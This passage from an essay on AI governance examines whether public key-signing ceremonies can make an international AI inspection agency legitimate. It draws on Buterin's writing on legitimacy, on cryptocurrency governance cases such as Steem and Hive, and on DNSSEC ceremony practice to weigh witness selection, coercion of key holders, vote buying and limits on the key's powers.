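A flawless ceremony would show that five people approved a particular program, but the program might still miss forbidden training, and the limit on training might be in the wrong place. Zcash's Orchard pool had a flaw in published code for four years, and inspection software would hardly be easier to review. Buterin similarly likens working hard to remove one last trust assumption, while the software still depends on somebody catching the bugs, to fitting a reinforced steel door in a house with open windows.

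Viewers may credit the ceremony with more than it can establish. Buterin lists process as one of six sources of legitimacy, along with brute force, continuity, fairness, performance and participation. People who accept a process tend to accept its results. A key ceremony produces only a signature, but a viewer who has watched careful people work for three hours may also become more confident in the rules.

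Separating the job of holding keys from the job of setting policy would help. Sigstore makes its key holders responsible for all policy changes. In the example, a council of member states instead decides which programs to approve and publishes its votes, and the list of approved programs includes a digest of the decision. Anyone can then trace a program back to the governments that voted for it.

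The remaining question is when a holder may refuse to sign. Letting holders refuse because they disagree with the council's decision would give three unelected people a veto over the policy of elected governments. It is easier to justify letting them refuse only when a seal is broken or the list does not match the decision. But holders with this narrower power cannot protect against a bad decision, so people who think the rules are wrong have to persuade the council to change them.

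### Witnesses whom the organisers invited

An agency can hold an open ceremony in front of witnesses who were never going to object. It could reduce this problem by letting critics, such as governments that refused to join, civil liberties groups and AI companies under inspection, choose some of the witnesses. But someone still has to decide which groups count as critics. American voters divided along party lines over outside election auditors, so a witness who reassures one group may alarm another.

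Drawing the witnesses at random from everyone who applied would remove most of the organisers' discretion. Members of the public could roll dice on camera to make the draw, as Coloradans do to choose which ballots to audit. A government might submit many applicants of its own, much as some people used multiple addresses to contribute repeatedly to Ethereum's setup. The agency would therefore have to verify identities, which would discourage some of the sceptics it most needs.

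Witnesses also need to examine the code. The 30-day notice would give them a chance to study it before the ceremony, which Todd did not have at Zcash's, and time to find an expert and prepare questions.

### People who cannot leave

Cryptocurrency users can escape bad key holders by switching to a copy of the system, a remedy that citizens lack. In Buterin's example, seven prominent people control the registry of names ending in .eth, and any four of them could transfer the best names to themselves. He is confident that the other users would then copy the registry, return the names to their rightful owners and switch to the copy.

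Something similar had already happened to a blockchain called Steem. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, which held about 20% of Steem's tokens, and won control of the chain after a fight over votes. The users made a copy named Hive that left out the tokens used in the takeover, including Sun's. Buterin concludes that ownership of the coins had always depended on a social contract rather than on who held the keys.

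If he is right, the people who control the .eth registry are trustworthy partly because their users could abandon them. People living under the AI agreement cannot copy the agency and switch to the copy. The agreement could not allow that, because a developer who could move to a friendlier inspector would not really be inspected. Governments can withdraw, but those that most want to may be the ones the inspections are meant to restrain.

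This affects what counts as evidence of legitimacy. Buterin defines legitimacy as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", in which each person goes along with an outcome because they expect everyone else to. He uses the word only descriptively, so something can be legitimate and still be horrible. When people can leave, their staying is some evidence that they accept the arrangement. Compliance with the agency would be much weaker evidence, since people might comply only to avoid a fine.

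A delay before decisions take effect can partly replace the option to leave. Buterin suggests a wait, such as 90 days, so that users who object can move elsewhere. The agency's waiting periods would instead give courts and parliaments time to act, which would help citizens only in countries where those institutions can overrule the government's representative.

### Votes and tokens as a substitute for leaving

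The agency could also invite the public to choose some of the holders, since Buterin thinks people are more likely to accept an outcome they helped choose. Many cryptocurrency projects have tried this by giving each token a vote, and he has criticized the results. A person can borrow tokens, use them to vote for something harmful, and return them without sharing the loss.

Votes are also cheap to buy. Suppose a bad decision would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each thinks their vote has a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. Voting for the decision then costs each voter an expected $1, so a $2 bribe is tempting. An attacker could buy all 1,000 votes for $2,000 and cause $100,000 of harm.

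Buterin prefers systems that give one vote to each verified person, or that reward proven participation. He warns that deciding what counts as participation already requires sound governance. An agency that gave votes to people who had watched its ceremonies would face this problem, because it would be choosing its own electorate.

Participation may not secure acceptance for long either. In 2021 Buterin wrote that Gitcoin Grants, a programme that funds public software projects, already had a high level of legitimacy. *TEMP CHECK*, a post on Gitcoin's governance forum about plans for the year from August 2026, quotes his definition of legitimacy and describes Gitcoin's as declining. This is one writer's judgment, but it comes from within an organisation that Buterin had presented as a model.

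### Holders under pressure

A government could threaten a holder's family, and the holder's signature would look the same as a willing one. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety rules, so he would require at least one of the three bodies in his scheme to have no military ties. The agency could also borrow his all-or-nothing signatures by using a single list for civilian and military data centres, though some governments would probably then refuse to join.

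APNIC's representative worries that the root key depends on one government. To avoid the same dependence, the agency could alternate ceremonies between two rival countries and let holders sign from elsewhere if the host country refused them entry.

Publicity makes the effects of coercion easier to notice, though it doesn't prevent coercion. A government that forces holders to sign has to get its program onto a public list, where outsiders can rebuild and study it. If it forces holders to stay away, viewers can see that they are absent. Neither the list nor the absences would reveal who made the threat. The United Nations brief lists whistleblower protections as one of its four methods, so that employees can credibly report on their employers' claims. Holders would need the same protections, and a safe place to live if they accused their own government.

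### Credit for a powerful office

Perhaps the most troubling objection is that a successful ceremony could make people comfortable with an institution they ought to fear. Buterin warns that when societies centralise control for safety, "the center is often itself the source of risk". One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Likewise, a mistake by the agency would reach every data centre at once, because they would all run the same approved software.

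Supporters could reply that governments will create such an agency anyway, and that a key handled in a public ceremony is better than one kept in a director's desk. But the first claim is part of what the critics dispute, since a reassuring ceremony might help governments win consent for an agency that the public would otherwise have rejected.

The more persuasive ceremonies are, the more serious this danger is. The official election videos raised trust only slightly, and the effect of a single video seems to fade within a week. If a key ceremony does no better, it will win little acceptance for an institution, whether that institution is dangerous or good.

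A better reply is to limit what the key can do. Buterin recommends confining votes to a few fixed choices and cites Uniswap, a token exchange whose voters can change only a 0.05% fee and how the exchange distributes tokens. The inspection machines could similarly restrict every approved program to reading records of chip use and sending a report in a fixed format. A thief with all seven keys could then falsify reports but could not copy a model or switch off a data centre. The key could also expire after five years unless the members' parliaments renewed the agency's mandate.

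Those limits would restrain the key more reliably than they would restrain the agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also proposes banning some AI research by law. An agency with powers of that kind could do a lot of harm without using the key to sign anything.

### When somebody breaks the script

The case for the ceremony is strongest when someone wants to misuse the key quickly. Suppose a large member state realises that the current software will expose a secret training run, and presses the agency to approve a more lenient version by Friday. A director who could sign alone might give in, and the public might never find out.

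With the ceremony, the state must first observe the notice period. The public log dates every draft, so even someone who cannot read the code can see that an approval after four days is a breach. The state also needs signatures from five of the seven holders. If the three holders whom governments didn't appoint all refuse, the other four cannot approve the program. Cameras record the refusal and the reasons for it, and journalists can ask the state why it rushed.

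A real emergency could look much the same. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* says that public scrutiny makes a ceremony much harder to design and carry out, and advises planners to prepare for a day when too few witnesses can attend. During the pandemic, ICANN had to accept keys sent by post and witnesses attending remotely. For such cases, APNIC advises, "if you vary it, document it, and show it".

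The agency could follow that advice and still abuse it by declaring an emergency whenever a powerful member state asked. To prevent this, a program approved without 30 days' notice in the example stops working after two weeks, and the inspection machines enforce the deadline themselves. To keep a lenient version in use, the state would have to get a new emergency approval every two weeks, each with five named signatures and an entry in the log.
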